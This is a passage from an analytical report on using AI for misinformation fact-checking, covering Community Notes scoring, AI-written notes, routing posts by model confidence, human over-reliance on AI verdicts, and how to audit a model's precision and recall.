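For note B, the equation gives a rating of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0 for right-leaning volunteers and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2 for left-leaning volunteers, which matches their actual ratings. Note B would narrowly win a simple vote, but most of its support comes from one side, so its intercept is low and X would not display it. Note A can get a high intercept only because both groups like it.

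The software also pulls every intercept towards zero, so that a note cannot get a high score from a handful of ratings. The pull has a fixed strength, so its effect shrinks as ratings accumulate. If it had the weight of five ratings, note A's intercept would be 0.4 × n ÷ (n + 5), where n is the number of ratings. The intercept would be 0.36 with 51 ratings, which is enough for display, but 0.33 with 22, so X would hold back an equally good note that had fewer ratings.

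Those two numbers are the median counts that Li and Bakker found for human notes and for their own AI notes. AI writers have to wait until enough users have requested a note, but volunteers can write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, volunteers had written 66% of theirs before the AI note arrived. Later notes have less time to collect ratings and are displayed less prominently, so comparing final scores would penalise the model for the delay caused by X's queue.

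### What volunteers made of the notes

Li and Bakker compared their AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human ones (18.02%), but the AI notes had come later and collected fewer ratings.

The researchers therefore looked at individual ratings. Volunteers near the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.785 out of 1 and rated AI notes about 0.10 higher. The researchers conclude that AI notes do better among people of different political viewpoints. The simple averages for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning volunteers support this, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. In the version of their statistical model that uses these three groups, the advantage was about 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning volunteers and only about 0.01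 for right-leaning ones. The version with a continuous scale predicts that volunteers prefer human notes if their rater factor is beyond about 0.55 on the right or about −1.0 on the left.

The advantage of AI notes also looks more modest when the same person rates both kinds of note. In 21,978 cases, a volunteer had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. When the researchers recalculated the notes' scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. AI notes also passed the display threshold slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

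This AI writer seems to have been about as good as the volunteers, and probably a little better. That is still important because a model can write far more notes than a volunteer. The ratings also provide some evidence on whether people reject a judgment because it comes from a machine, since X labels AI notes as such and volunteers still rated them well. But people who join Community Notes may be more open to AI notes than the general public, and Li and Bakker were evaluating a system they had built.

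The ratings also show where the model was weak. Volunteers can give reasons for their ratings, and they marked AI notes as "not needed" in 36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This often happened when the model took a joke, satire or an opinion literally and corrected it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by giving the model information about the post's author and the audience's reactions. The model's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which often require specialised tools it lacked.

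This looks like the failure to recognise sarcasm that Wojtczak and colleagues found in older models, but it does less damage on X than it would at Meta. The public never sees a model's pedantic note about a joke if volunteers decline to rate it helpful, whereas the joke's author has to appeal if a model removes it.

### Why the success rates differ

Purnell's R Street study seems to contradict the field evaluation's finding that X displayed a smaller share of notes from Li and Bakker's AI writer than from volunteers. Purnell examined all 423,915 notes that volunteers and AI writers submitted from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

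| | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | AI notes rated helpful, of those with a verdict | Human notes rated helpful, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | 92% | 81% |

The main reason is probably the choice of posts. AI writers see only posts for which enough users have requested a note, and these are likely to be misleading and to have an audience that can rate the notes. Volunteers can write about any post, however obscure. R Street's comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the writing and the choice of post. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where the human success rate was 18.0%, twice the rate for human notes in general. R Street also covers 24 active AI writers, while Li and Bakker cover only one.

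The right-hand columns of the table show what Purnell calls the verdict success rate, the share of notes rated helpful among those that X's software has finally judged helpful or not helpful. The percentages for Li and Bakker are calculated from their published rates. AI notes score higher on this measure in both studies. The measure removes much of the penalty for arriving late, which is a good reason to use it.

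However, it also leaves out most notes. Purnell's figures imply that about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. The others include notes that too few people rated, and notes that X held back because their support came from only one side. Counting polarising notes as unfinished raises the success rate of whoever writes many of them. Purnell suggests that directing volunteers towards writers with high verdict success rates could nearly double the number of corrections users see. This assumes that the unrated notes are about as good as the rated ones. They may well be worse, or at least less interesting, since people chose not to rate them.

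Even so, volunteers' attention is scarce, and AI writers seem to need less of it for each note that is displayed. Purnell calculates that it took 304 ratings to produce one displayed AI note and 908 to produce one displayed human note. Some of that gap must also come from the choice of posts. AI and human notes took about the same time to reach a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours, so the model's writing speed did not make the rating process faster.

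Estimates of how much of Community Notes is now AI-written also vary. AI writers produced 7.4% of notes over R Street's seven months, but their monthly share rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March. They wrote 13.9% of displayed notes, because X displayed their notes more often. In a May 2026 headline in Indicator, Alexios Mantzarlis put the figure at 50%, from eight bots. If that is a share of all notes written, AI output must have risen about sevenfold in two months. If it is a share of displayed notes, AI writers would need to write only about a third of all notes, assuming R Street's success rates still held. *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes*, published the same month by Yilin Gong and Siqi Wu, also describes the whole population of AI writers. Any comparison between such studies has to specify the dates and whether it counts notes written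 or displayed.

The number of operators may matter more than the share of notes written by AI. Human volunteers wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout the period R Street studied, so AI notes seem to have added to theirs. But if eight accounts do write half of the notes, a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of corrections at once. The volunteers who might catch it have limited time and cannot look up who runs the accounts.

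### A helpful note can be wrong

Both studies' success rates record whether volunteers found a note helpful, and volunteers may rate a note without opening its links. The rates don't compare the notes with a professional fact-checker's labels, and none of these figures measures whether the notes are true.

The scoring model gives a low intercept to a false note that pleases only one side, which makes that kind of error less likely. It doesn't protect against a false belief that both sides share, and it can also block a true note. If a false claim is popular among right-leaning users, for example, they may rate an accurate correction poorly, and the software will treat the correction as partisan. The model can't distinguish whether one side rejected a note because it was biased or because it was unwelcome.

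The reasons volunteers gave for their ratings in Li and Bakker's study support the same conclusion. They called the note incorrect in 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of critical ratings of human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's advantage came from its sources and its neutral language. Both improve a correction, but a model can write a calm, well-sourced note that is wrong.

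Li and Bakker also checked the quality of the sources and found that AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sites on average. But their ratings covered only 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes, partly because many links led to social media. Even when a site is reliable, the linked page may not support the note. If the model corrected the garlic-water post with a link to a respected medical journal, somebody would still have to read the article to check whether it mentions measles.

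### Is manual fact-checking over?

Mike Caulfield, who specialises in teaching people to check online sources, went further in November 2026 and argued that manual fact-checking is over. He also ran his own test on 82 photographs.

A test of that size can show that a model is useful, but not that its errors are rare enough to stop checking its decisions. Even a perfect score on 82 photographs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, a model judging 10,000 posts a day would make about 360 mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that the photographs are a random sample of those the model would judge in practice. Results for photographs don't carry over to written claims without a picture, or to deciding whether a joke needs correcting.

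Caulfield's claim is more plausible for searching than for fact-checking as a whole. Li and Bakker's model could gather sources and draft a correction without human help, but it relied on work that people had already done. Its notes cited the news agency Reuters more often than human notes did (7.7% against 1.6%), as well as the fact-checking site Snopes (3.9% against 0.7%). If a rumour started an hour ago, reporters may not have looked into it yet, and the model would have no reporting to cite.

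## The case for dividing posts by the model's confidence

A model that finds no reporting on a new rumour may do little better than guessing. Supporters of routing would let the model decide only the posts it is confident about and send the rest to reviewers.

Dividing posts by the model's confidence can help reviewers catch more wrong flags without reading more posts. The hypothetical queue has 600 flags, 200 of them wrong. Suppose the model has low confidence in 200 of the 600, and half of those are wrong, compared with a quarter of the other 400. A perfect reviewer who read only the low-confidence flags would catch 100 of the wrong ones. If she read 200 flags at random, she would catch about 67.

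### From repeated runs to a routing decision

The classifier in the garlic-water example produced a single score. An LLM that searches the web and writes a fact-check doesn't automatically come with a score like that, so researchers often estimate its confidence by repeated sampling. LLMs choose their words partly at random, which means the same model can reach different verdicts on the same post. Suppose a platform runs one on the garlic-water post 50 times, and 46 runs conclude that the claim is false. The platform records "false" as the verdict and calculates the confidence as follows:

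**confidence = runs that reach the most common verdict ÷ all runs = 46 ÷ 50 = 0.92**

With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5, which would mean that the runs split evenly.

The platform then chooses a threshold using a set of posts with reference labels. For each possible threshold, it calculates how accurate the whole system would be if the model decided the posts above it and people decided the rest. If 0.62 gives the best result, the model decides the garlic-water post, while a post on which only 28 of 50 runs agree (0.56) goes to a reviewer.

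This method takes a lot of computing because the model must run dozens of times on every post. It also measures consistency, not accuracy. A model may make the same error about measles in all 50 runs. Its confidence would then be 1.0, and no reviewer would see the post.

A threshold on the model's confidence also ignores how good the reviewer is. An approach called learning to defer takes both into account. Developers train a system on past items for which they know whether the model was right and whether a person was right. For each new post, the system estimates both probabilities and applies a simple rule:

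**send the post to a person if P(person is right) > P(model is right)**

A post in a language that none of the reviewers speak might therefore stay with the model even at a confidence of 0.56, because the reviewers would probably do worse. The platform can also require a minimum difference between the two probabilities, so it doesn't spend a reviewer's time on a tiny expected improvement.

### Google DeepMind's test on 1,918 sentences

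The strongest evidence for routing comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that tested it on a fact-verification task. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, rather than social media posts. One sentence, which the paper describes as representative, states that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

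The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected quotations as evidence, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any run that broke their formatting rules, which left about 33 valid runs on average. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

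Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific judged the same sentences after doing their own online research. The researchers counted an answer of "can't confidently assess" as wrong. That scoring was a little harsh, since a moderator who was equally unsure could escalate the post.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
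| AI | 87.7% |
| Routing: crowdworkers' vote on 280 sentences, AI on the rest | 89.3% |

An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but the AI was ahead on either figure.

The crowdworkers' vote decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which is 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The benefit to the whole system is the share of sentences that people decided, multiplied by their advantage on them:

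**0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points**

This accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%, which was statistically significant. It amounts to about 30 more correct answers.

Those 30 additional correct answers took about 1,540 judgments, or roughly 51 each, because each of the 280 sentences received about 5.5 judgments. Crowdworkers in the next round of the study made about 14 judgments an hour, so each additional correct answer would take about 3.6 hours at that rate. Using only one reviewer per post would cost less but also gain less. Individual crowdworkers in that next round scored 67.3% on the 280 sentences without help, which would have improved the whole system by about one point. Even so, having people judge all 1,918 sentences would have cost far more and produced worse results than the AI alone.

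The 89.3% is probably slightly too high. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked best on these sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set to test it on. When they later collected new judgments from crowdworkers, the best thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72. That is reassuring, but this check used the same sentences and the same AI answers.

### Informative confidence and different errors

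Routing can only improve on the model if the model's confidence is informative and if people make different mistakes from the model.

In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence helped show which of its answers were likely to be right. Their figures imply that it was right about 92% of the time on the 1,638 sentences that weren't sent to people, compared with 60.5% on those that were. Confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy on average, without being useful in this way. For example, a model that is right 88% of the time could report 88% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but a platform couldn't use its confidence to choose which posts people should review.

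Sending low-confidence items to people also helps only if people judge those items more accurately than the AI does. The crowdworkers found the low-confidence sentences harder too. Their vote was right on 71.3% of them, compared with about 82% of the other sentences. Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell further, to 60.5%. If the crowdworkers' accuracy had fallen to the same level, their 1,540 judgments would have produced no improvement.

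Routing also leaves many of the model's errors uncorrected, even when it meets both conditions. The model made about 236 mistakes, and more than half of them, about 125, were in sentences it kept rather than sent to a person. Even if reviewers had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

On a social media platform, those unseen mistakes might include many misread jokes, unless confidence indicates intent more reliably in newer models than in the ones Wojtczak and colleagues tested.

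### Ten groups of crowdworkers

The AI had already researched the 280 sentences before the crowdworkers saw them, so Jain and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they could see some of its work. It wasn't obvious that they would, because the AI was less accurate than they were on these sentences. The researchers divided a pool of crowdworkers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

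- One group saw only the AI's searches and their results.
- One group saw the search results and the evidence the AI had selected, which consisted of short quotations copied word for word from web pages.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's explanation, its verdict and its confidence score.
- One group saw a "debate" between two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

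Search results with evidence were the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement, raising individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. The debate group did worst, at 64.9%, though its difference from the group without help could be due to chance.

The result for evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the baseline. If none of them had a real effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ from the baseline by this much. Evidence also did significantly better than only debate and the verdict with a confidence score, not the other forms of help.

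The results are more informative when we separate the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

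The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other two figures in that row. The explanation and verdict helped crowdworkers more than evidence alone when the AI was right, but they also led many to accept its wrong verdicts, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Crowdworkers who saw a verdict with a confidence score, but no explanation, also did significantly worse than the unassisted group when the AI was wrong. This is surprising, since every score on these 280 sentences was 62% or lower, and they had been told in the instructions that the score was the likelihood that the AI's verdict was right. Crowdworkers who saw only a verdict also seemed to do worse than the unassisted group, but that difference could be due to chance.

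Warnings and bonuses did not prevent over-reliance either. Crowdworkers saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's output could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, people without help were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's explanation and verdict still over-relied on them.

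Debate and search results alone neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

Evidence may have worked better because it saved people some searching but left the conclusion to them. If a reviewer saw quotations from medical sources about measles beside the garlic-water post, she would still have to decide whether they contradicted the caption. A model that misread one of those sources might give her a wrong verdict, but the quotation would still be accurate. The quotation might be irrelevant or come from an unreliable site, and the researchers warned crowdworkers about both. Every form of help made people slower, so evidence improved accuracy but not speed.

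The researchers then collected more judgments from crowdworkers who saw evidence, so they could take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, the highest in the study.

### What happened as crowdworkers gained practice

The evidence may not account for the whole improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% is based on judgments from the first round of the study, while the 91.3% comes from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before, so some participants had had more practice.

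In the final round, individual crowdworkers without help scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round.

| Help for crowdworkers in the final round | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, with a confidence score | 88.9% |

Routing to unassisted people had improved by a full point since the first round, so practice could explain at least half of the earlier two-point rise. Evidence added only 0.2 points, and on the 280 sentences its effect was not statistically significant. Showing everything, including the confidence score, now reduced individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

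Routing still helped after this change, since all four versions were more accurate than the AI's 87.7%, but the help that had seemed best in the earlier rounds lost its advantage. Platform moderators who check posts every day are probably more like the practised crowdworkers than the new ones, so they may gain less from evidence than the 91.3% suggests. But no moderators took part, and experience applying platform rules isn't the same as practice researching facts.

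Jain and colleagues also see a problem for learning to defer, which usually treats a person's ability as fixed. A system trained on the crowdworkers' first-round performance would underestimate them by the final round and send them too few sentences. If the models improved instead, people would have an advantage on fewer items, and the system would send them too many. A platform would have to keep measuring the performance of both people and models and adjust its threshold.

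### Why routing has added less on other tasks

The main objection to routing is that its benefit hasn't reliably reappeared on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried 260 configurations across a range of safety-related tasks, and even the best routing policy for each averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the model or people. Jain also led that project, so the objection doesn't come from opponents of routing.

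He also led an earlier follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested routing on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three crowdworkers each answered it once. On 952 test questions, the model alone scored 68.9% and the best routing method 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the improvement was real.

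Their results were more encouraging on factual questions that require a web search, the closest match to Jain and colleagues' task. Routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, also a gain of 1.6 points. But there were only 180 of them, so the gain was three more correct answers.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the small overall benefit. The model was 19 points more accurate than the crowdworkers' majority vote, compared with about seven points in the Google DeepMind study, so it was rarely worth asking a person. The model and the crowdworkers also made many of the same errors, and the vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Finally, the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

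The last of these seems to have limited the gains most. A router that always chose correctly between the model and the reviewers would have added 8.9 points, but the real ones added 0.4. Better reviewers would have raised the maximum possible gain, but most of the available improvement was lost because the routing methods failed to identify which questions to send to them.

How the researchers measured confidence may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues trained their AI for one task and let it search the web again in every run, so disagreement between runs may have been a good sign that the evidence was unclear. Xu and colleagues used a general model across very different tasks and asked it to state its confidence. Both follow-up studies also chose their thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. This is a stricter test than the original study's and could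 explain some of the difference.

Misinformation flags include both kinds of problem. Checking whether garlic water cures measles resembles checking Jain and colleagues' sentences, since it involves a short factual claim and plenty of published evidence. Judging whether a sarcastic post insinuates something false is probably closer to the deception questions. A platform could test routing separately for health claims and satire, using recent posts with reference labels and the reviewers who would do the work. If those reviewers were no better than the model on low-confidence satire, sending it to them would add cost and delay without improving accuracy.

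## How accurate the flags are and what an audit can show

To choose sensibly between a model and its reviewers, a platform needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. The Google DeepMind study compared its AI with crowdworkers, not moderators, and Meta has not published the tests behind its claim that its systems make fewer mistakes than people. Most other recent measurements compare models with professional fact-checkers or medical experts.

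### Scores against professional fact-checkers

Users on X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues (2026) hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 such posts in English. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3 gave the same verdict as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

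An earlier version of that study, *@Grok Is This True?*, was less favourable to the models. On 100 posts, Grok's public bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement between fact-checkers. However, versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the developer interface did about as well as the fact-checkers, so the later version's larger sample may not be the only reason the results differ.

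The 59.3% figure is the right benchmark for Grok-3, but a model could score higher. Suppose each fact-checker is right 77% of the time, their errors are independent, and two of them never make the same mistake on the same post. Two fact-checkers would then agree on 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of posts, while a perfect model would agree with each of them on 77%. A score near 59% therefore suggests that the model could replace a fact-checker about as well as another fact-checker could. It doesn't prove equal accuracy, because a model could also reach 59% by sharing some of the fact-checkers' mistakes.

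Agreement also depends on how fine the rating scale is. Of the posts that both bots rated, the two gave different verdicts on 47.4%, but one called the claim true and the other called it false on only 13.6%. The other disagreements were of degree, which may matter little to a platform that only has to decide whether to flag a post.

DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, used a much finer scale. They tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 American political claims and compared the answers with ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model had to choose one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. A model that answered "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" was therefore counted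 as wrong, although either rating would justify a flag.

Standard models did poorly, models that reason step by step did little better, and web search helped only moderately. When DeVerna and Yan gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the average macro F1 score rose by 233%. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it across the six ratings. This result is encouraging only for rumours that somebody has already checked.

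Accuracy figures can also leave out claims on which a model gives no verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five LLMs on 61,514 claims in several languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but it gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. The accuracy figure must cover only the claims it judged, so GPT-4o correctly classified about 42% of the whole set. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B was only 63.8% accurate but rarely withheld a verdict, so it correctly classified about 57%. These are old models, but the same problem affects any system that can answer "unclear". A platform has to decide who will handle the posts left without a verdict before it can tell which model is better.

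Some tests measure signs of disinformation rather than falsehood itself. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* reports that an LLM built for AI4Trust, a European research project, looks for 42 common signs, such as emotionally manipulative language, and agreed with human fact-checkers 70% of the time. A true post can contain several of those signs. The project's developers want the tool to suggest claims for journalists to investigate, a more limited task than deciding what to remove.

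### Gaps in the reference labels

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's gave a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". A test set built from such articles contains few accurate claims, so it is a poor measure of how often a model flags accurate posts by mistake. The accurate claims it does contain were also doubtful enough to attract a fact-checker's attention, unlike most of the 9,500 accurate posts on the hypothetical platform.

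Posts that ordinary users doubt seem to be a more even mixture of true and false. Of 19,042 posts from early 2026 that Grok labeled true or false, it labeled 51.4% true. These labels may be wrong. In a sample, a search-based model from Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" labels and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims that the Perplexity model couldn't resolve.

Auditors can't use Community Notes to identify accurate posts. X's rules allow it to display notes that call a post misleading, but not notes that call a post accurate. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no note. A researcher who treated every post without a note as accurate would often count a model's correct flags as errors.

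Old claims may also be easier to judge than new ones. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, an LLM working alone was 78% accurate on claims from before 2023 and 71% accurate on later ones. One possible reason is that the model had seen discussions of the older claims during training.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) measured how much more credible models rated genuine news than misinformation. When the misinformation came from fact-checkers' archives, the gap was between 2.1 and 2.4 points for three small models. For the two models that also rated newly generated misinformation, the gap was 1.8 and 1.5 points smaller on those items, so most of it disappeared. The two collections also differ in format and source, so the researchers do not conclude that generated misinformation is inherently harder to detect. But a platform that tests its model only on archived fact-checks could be overestimating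 how well it handles today's posts.

Finally, people sometimes write reference labels after seeing a model's answer, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

A platform might try to avoid these problems by using its own reviewers' decisions. If reviewers overturn few flags, the model would seem to be accurate. But the overturn rate depends on the reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's:

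**overturn rate = (share of flags that are wrong × share of wrong flags that reviewers reject) + (share of flags that are right × share of right flags that reviewers reject)**

In the queue of 600 flags, 200 are wrong. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. They overturn 120 + 40 = 160 flags, or 27%. Now suppose a better model produces only 100 wrong flags in 600, and reviewers reject 90% of those and 14% of the right ones. They overturn 90 + 70 = 160 flags, again 27%, even though the second model's precision is 83% and the first's is 67%.

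If the platform knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

**share of flags that are wrong = (overturn rate − share of right flags rejected) ÷ (share of wrong flags rejected − share of right flags rejected)**

For the first model, this gives (0.267 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.33, which is correct. But to learn the reviewers' two error rates, the platform has to check a sample of their decisions against more reliable labels. Even then, it would know nothing about the 9,400 posts the model didn't flag.

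### Sampling the unflagged posts

Suppose auditors draw 470 of the 9,400 unflagged posts at random and find that 5 are misinformation. They sampled one post in 20, so they estimate that 5 × 20 = 100 of the unflagged posts are misinformation. If 400 of the flags are right, the estimated recall is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 80%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five pieces of misinformation. Another random sample of 470 might easily have included two or nine. Statisticians usually treat a count of rare events like this as a Poisson variable, which gives a count of 5 a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 11.67. Multiplying those limits by 20 gives a range of about 32 to 233 missed posts.

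| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation among the 470 sampled posts | 1.62 | 5 | 11.67 |
| Misinformation among all 9,400 unflagged posts | 32 | 100 | 233 |
| Recall | 93% | 80% | 63% |

This audit can't distinguish a recall of 93% from a recall of 63%. A recall of 93% might justify letting the model choose which posts people review, but at 63% the model would miss more than a third of all misinformation.

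Precision takes much less checking to measure, because right and wrong flags are both common. If auditors check 120 of the 600 flags and find 80 right, precision is probably between about 58% and 75%. They would need to check several times as many unflagged posts to get a similarly useful estimate of recall. If they checked 1,880 and found 20 that should have been flagged, for instance, the range for recall would narrow to between about 72% and 87%.

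The auditors could spread this work over four weeks by sampling 67 unflagged posts a day, as long as nobody changes the model in the meantime. This works because the width of the range depends mainly on how many pieces of misinformation they find.

Auditors' mistakes matter much more in the sample of unflagged posts than in the sample of flagged ones. If auditors wrongly label 1% of accurate posts as misinformation, they will count about five accurate posts as misses, in addition to the five real ones. The estimated number of misses would roughly double, and the estimated recall would fall from 80% to about 67%, even though the model was no worse.

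### An audit of flagged and unflagged entries

Three recent studies of cancer information show that what an audit can reveal depends heavily on which items people check. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025), experts checked both flagged and unflagged items. These were entries in CIViC, a public database of published findings about particular cancer mutations, rather than social media posts. A typical entry might record that tumours with a certain mutation respond to a certain drug. Anyone can contribute an entry, and a small team of experts checks it.

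The researchers' system selects the five most relevant passages from the source paper. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained for the task then checks three times whether those passages support the database entry. The system flags the entry as a suspected error unless all three answers match what the entry implies.

When the researchers checked 90 randomly chosen real entries, only 4 of the 14 flagged ones contained an error. On their test set, the system labelled up to 85% of claims correctly, which looks as good as an expert, since experts labelling such claims agreed with each other 77.9% of the time.

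The composition of the test set probably explains much of this difference. About a third of its claims were supported by the evidence, a third were contradicted and a third were impossible to settle. The researchers also altered or generated more than half of the claims to imitate common errors. Only about 8% of the entries in the random sample of real entries had errors. When errors are that rare, even a small rate of false alarms among the correct entries can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

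The random sample also included 76 unflagged entries, 3 of which had errors. Reisle and colleagues conclude that reviewing the flagged entries, fewer than a fifth of the total, would catch 57.2% of all errors. That percentage is 4 of the 7 errors in the sample. Its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 90%, so the study can't show that the system catches more than half.

One expert then reviewed all 278 flagged entries among the 1,431 that the system had processed. Of the 245 that could be checked against the paper's text, 91 needed revision, had revisions pending or had already been rejected. The precision in this much larger sample was therefore 37%. If 3 in 76 of the 1,153 unflagged entries also had errors, the system missed about 46, and its recall would be 91 ÷ 137, or 66%. Because that error rate is based on only three entries with errors, recall could be anywhere from roughly 41% to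 91%. The calculation also assumes that the expert counted errors the same way in both reviews.

About a quarter of the 66 flagged entries that still needed work had become outdated when CIViC introduced a new way of recording combinations of mutations. Misinformation labels can also become outdated when medical advice changes, so auditors have to decide whether to judge a post by what people knew when it appeared or by what they know now.

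This was also the only one of the three studies in which experts rated the models' explanations. They found major problems in 14% of the explanations by GPT-4.1, the best of the four models rated.

### An audit of posts on which models agreed

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,213 English-language posts from Reddit communities about cancer. Misinformation was rare, so the researchers used models to choose which posts experts would label. Alibaba's Qwen flagged 1,813 posts, and three other models also flagged 369 of those. They drew 200 posts from the 369 and 200 from posts the models agreed were not misinformation.

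Two cancer-care experts labelled the 400 posts independently, and an oncologist resolved their disagreements. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). They found only 161 posts that contained misinformation, so at least 39 of the 200 posts that four models had unanimously flagged were false alarms by the experts' labels. Even when several models agree, about one flag in five may be wrong.

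The researchers then tested 21 LLMs against these labels. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash both found 98% of the misinformation and correctly cleared 83% of the other posts. Neither figure is much evidence of how the models would do on ordinary Reddit posts.

The 83% understates GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary posts. When the researchers ran it on the rest of the collection, it flagged 2,933 posts. If it wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary posts, it would have flagged more than 20,000. Its false alarms in the test were probably concentrated among the posts that four other models had already misjudged.

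The 98% is probably too high, because nearly all the misinformation in the test came from posts that four models had already recognised. The results for the full collection support this. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were flagged by both. If each model found 98% of all misinformation, their shared flags would include at least 96% of it, so the collection could contain at most about 1,800 pieces of misinformation. At least two in five of GPT-4o's flags and more than half of Gemini's would then be wrong. So either the models miss far more than 2% of misinformation, or many of their flags are wrong, or both.

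The choice of posts may also explain why newer models scored only slightly higher than older ones. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) had the best overall score, 0.896, but GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 0.891. A test of mostly clear cases can't show whether the newer model is better at borderline ones. Pessianzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out ambiguous posts and that their results may not apply to the full collection.

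### An audit with 50 human labels

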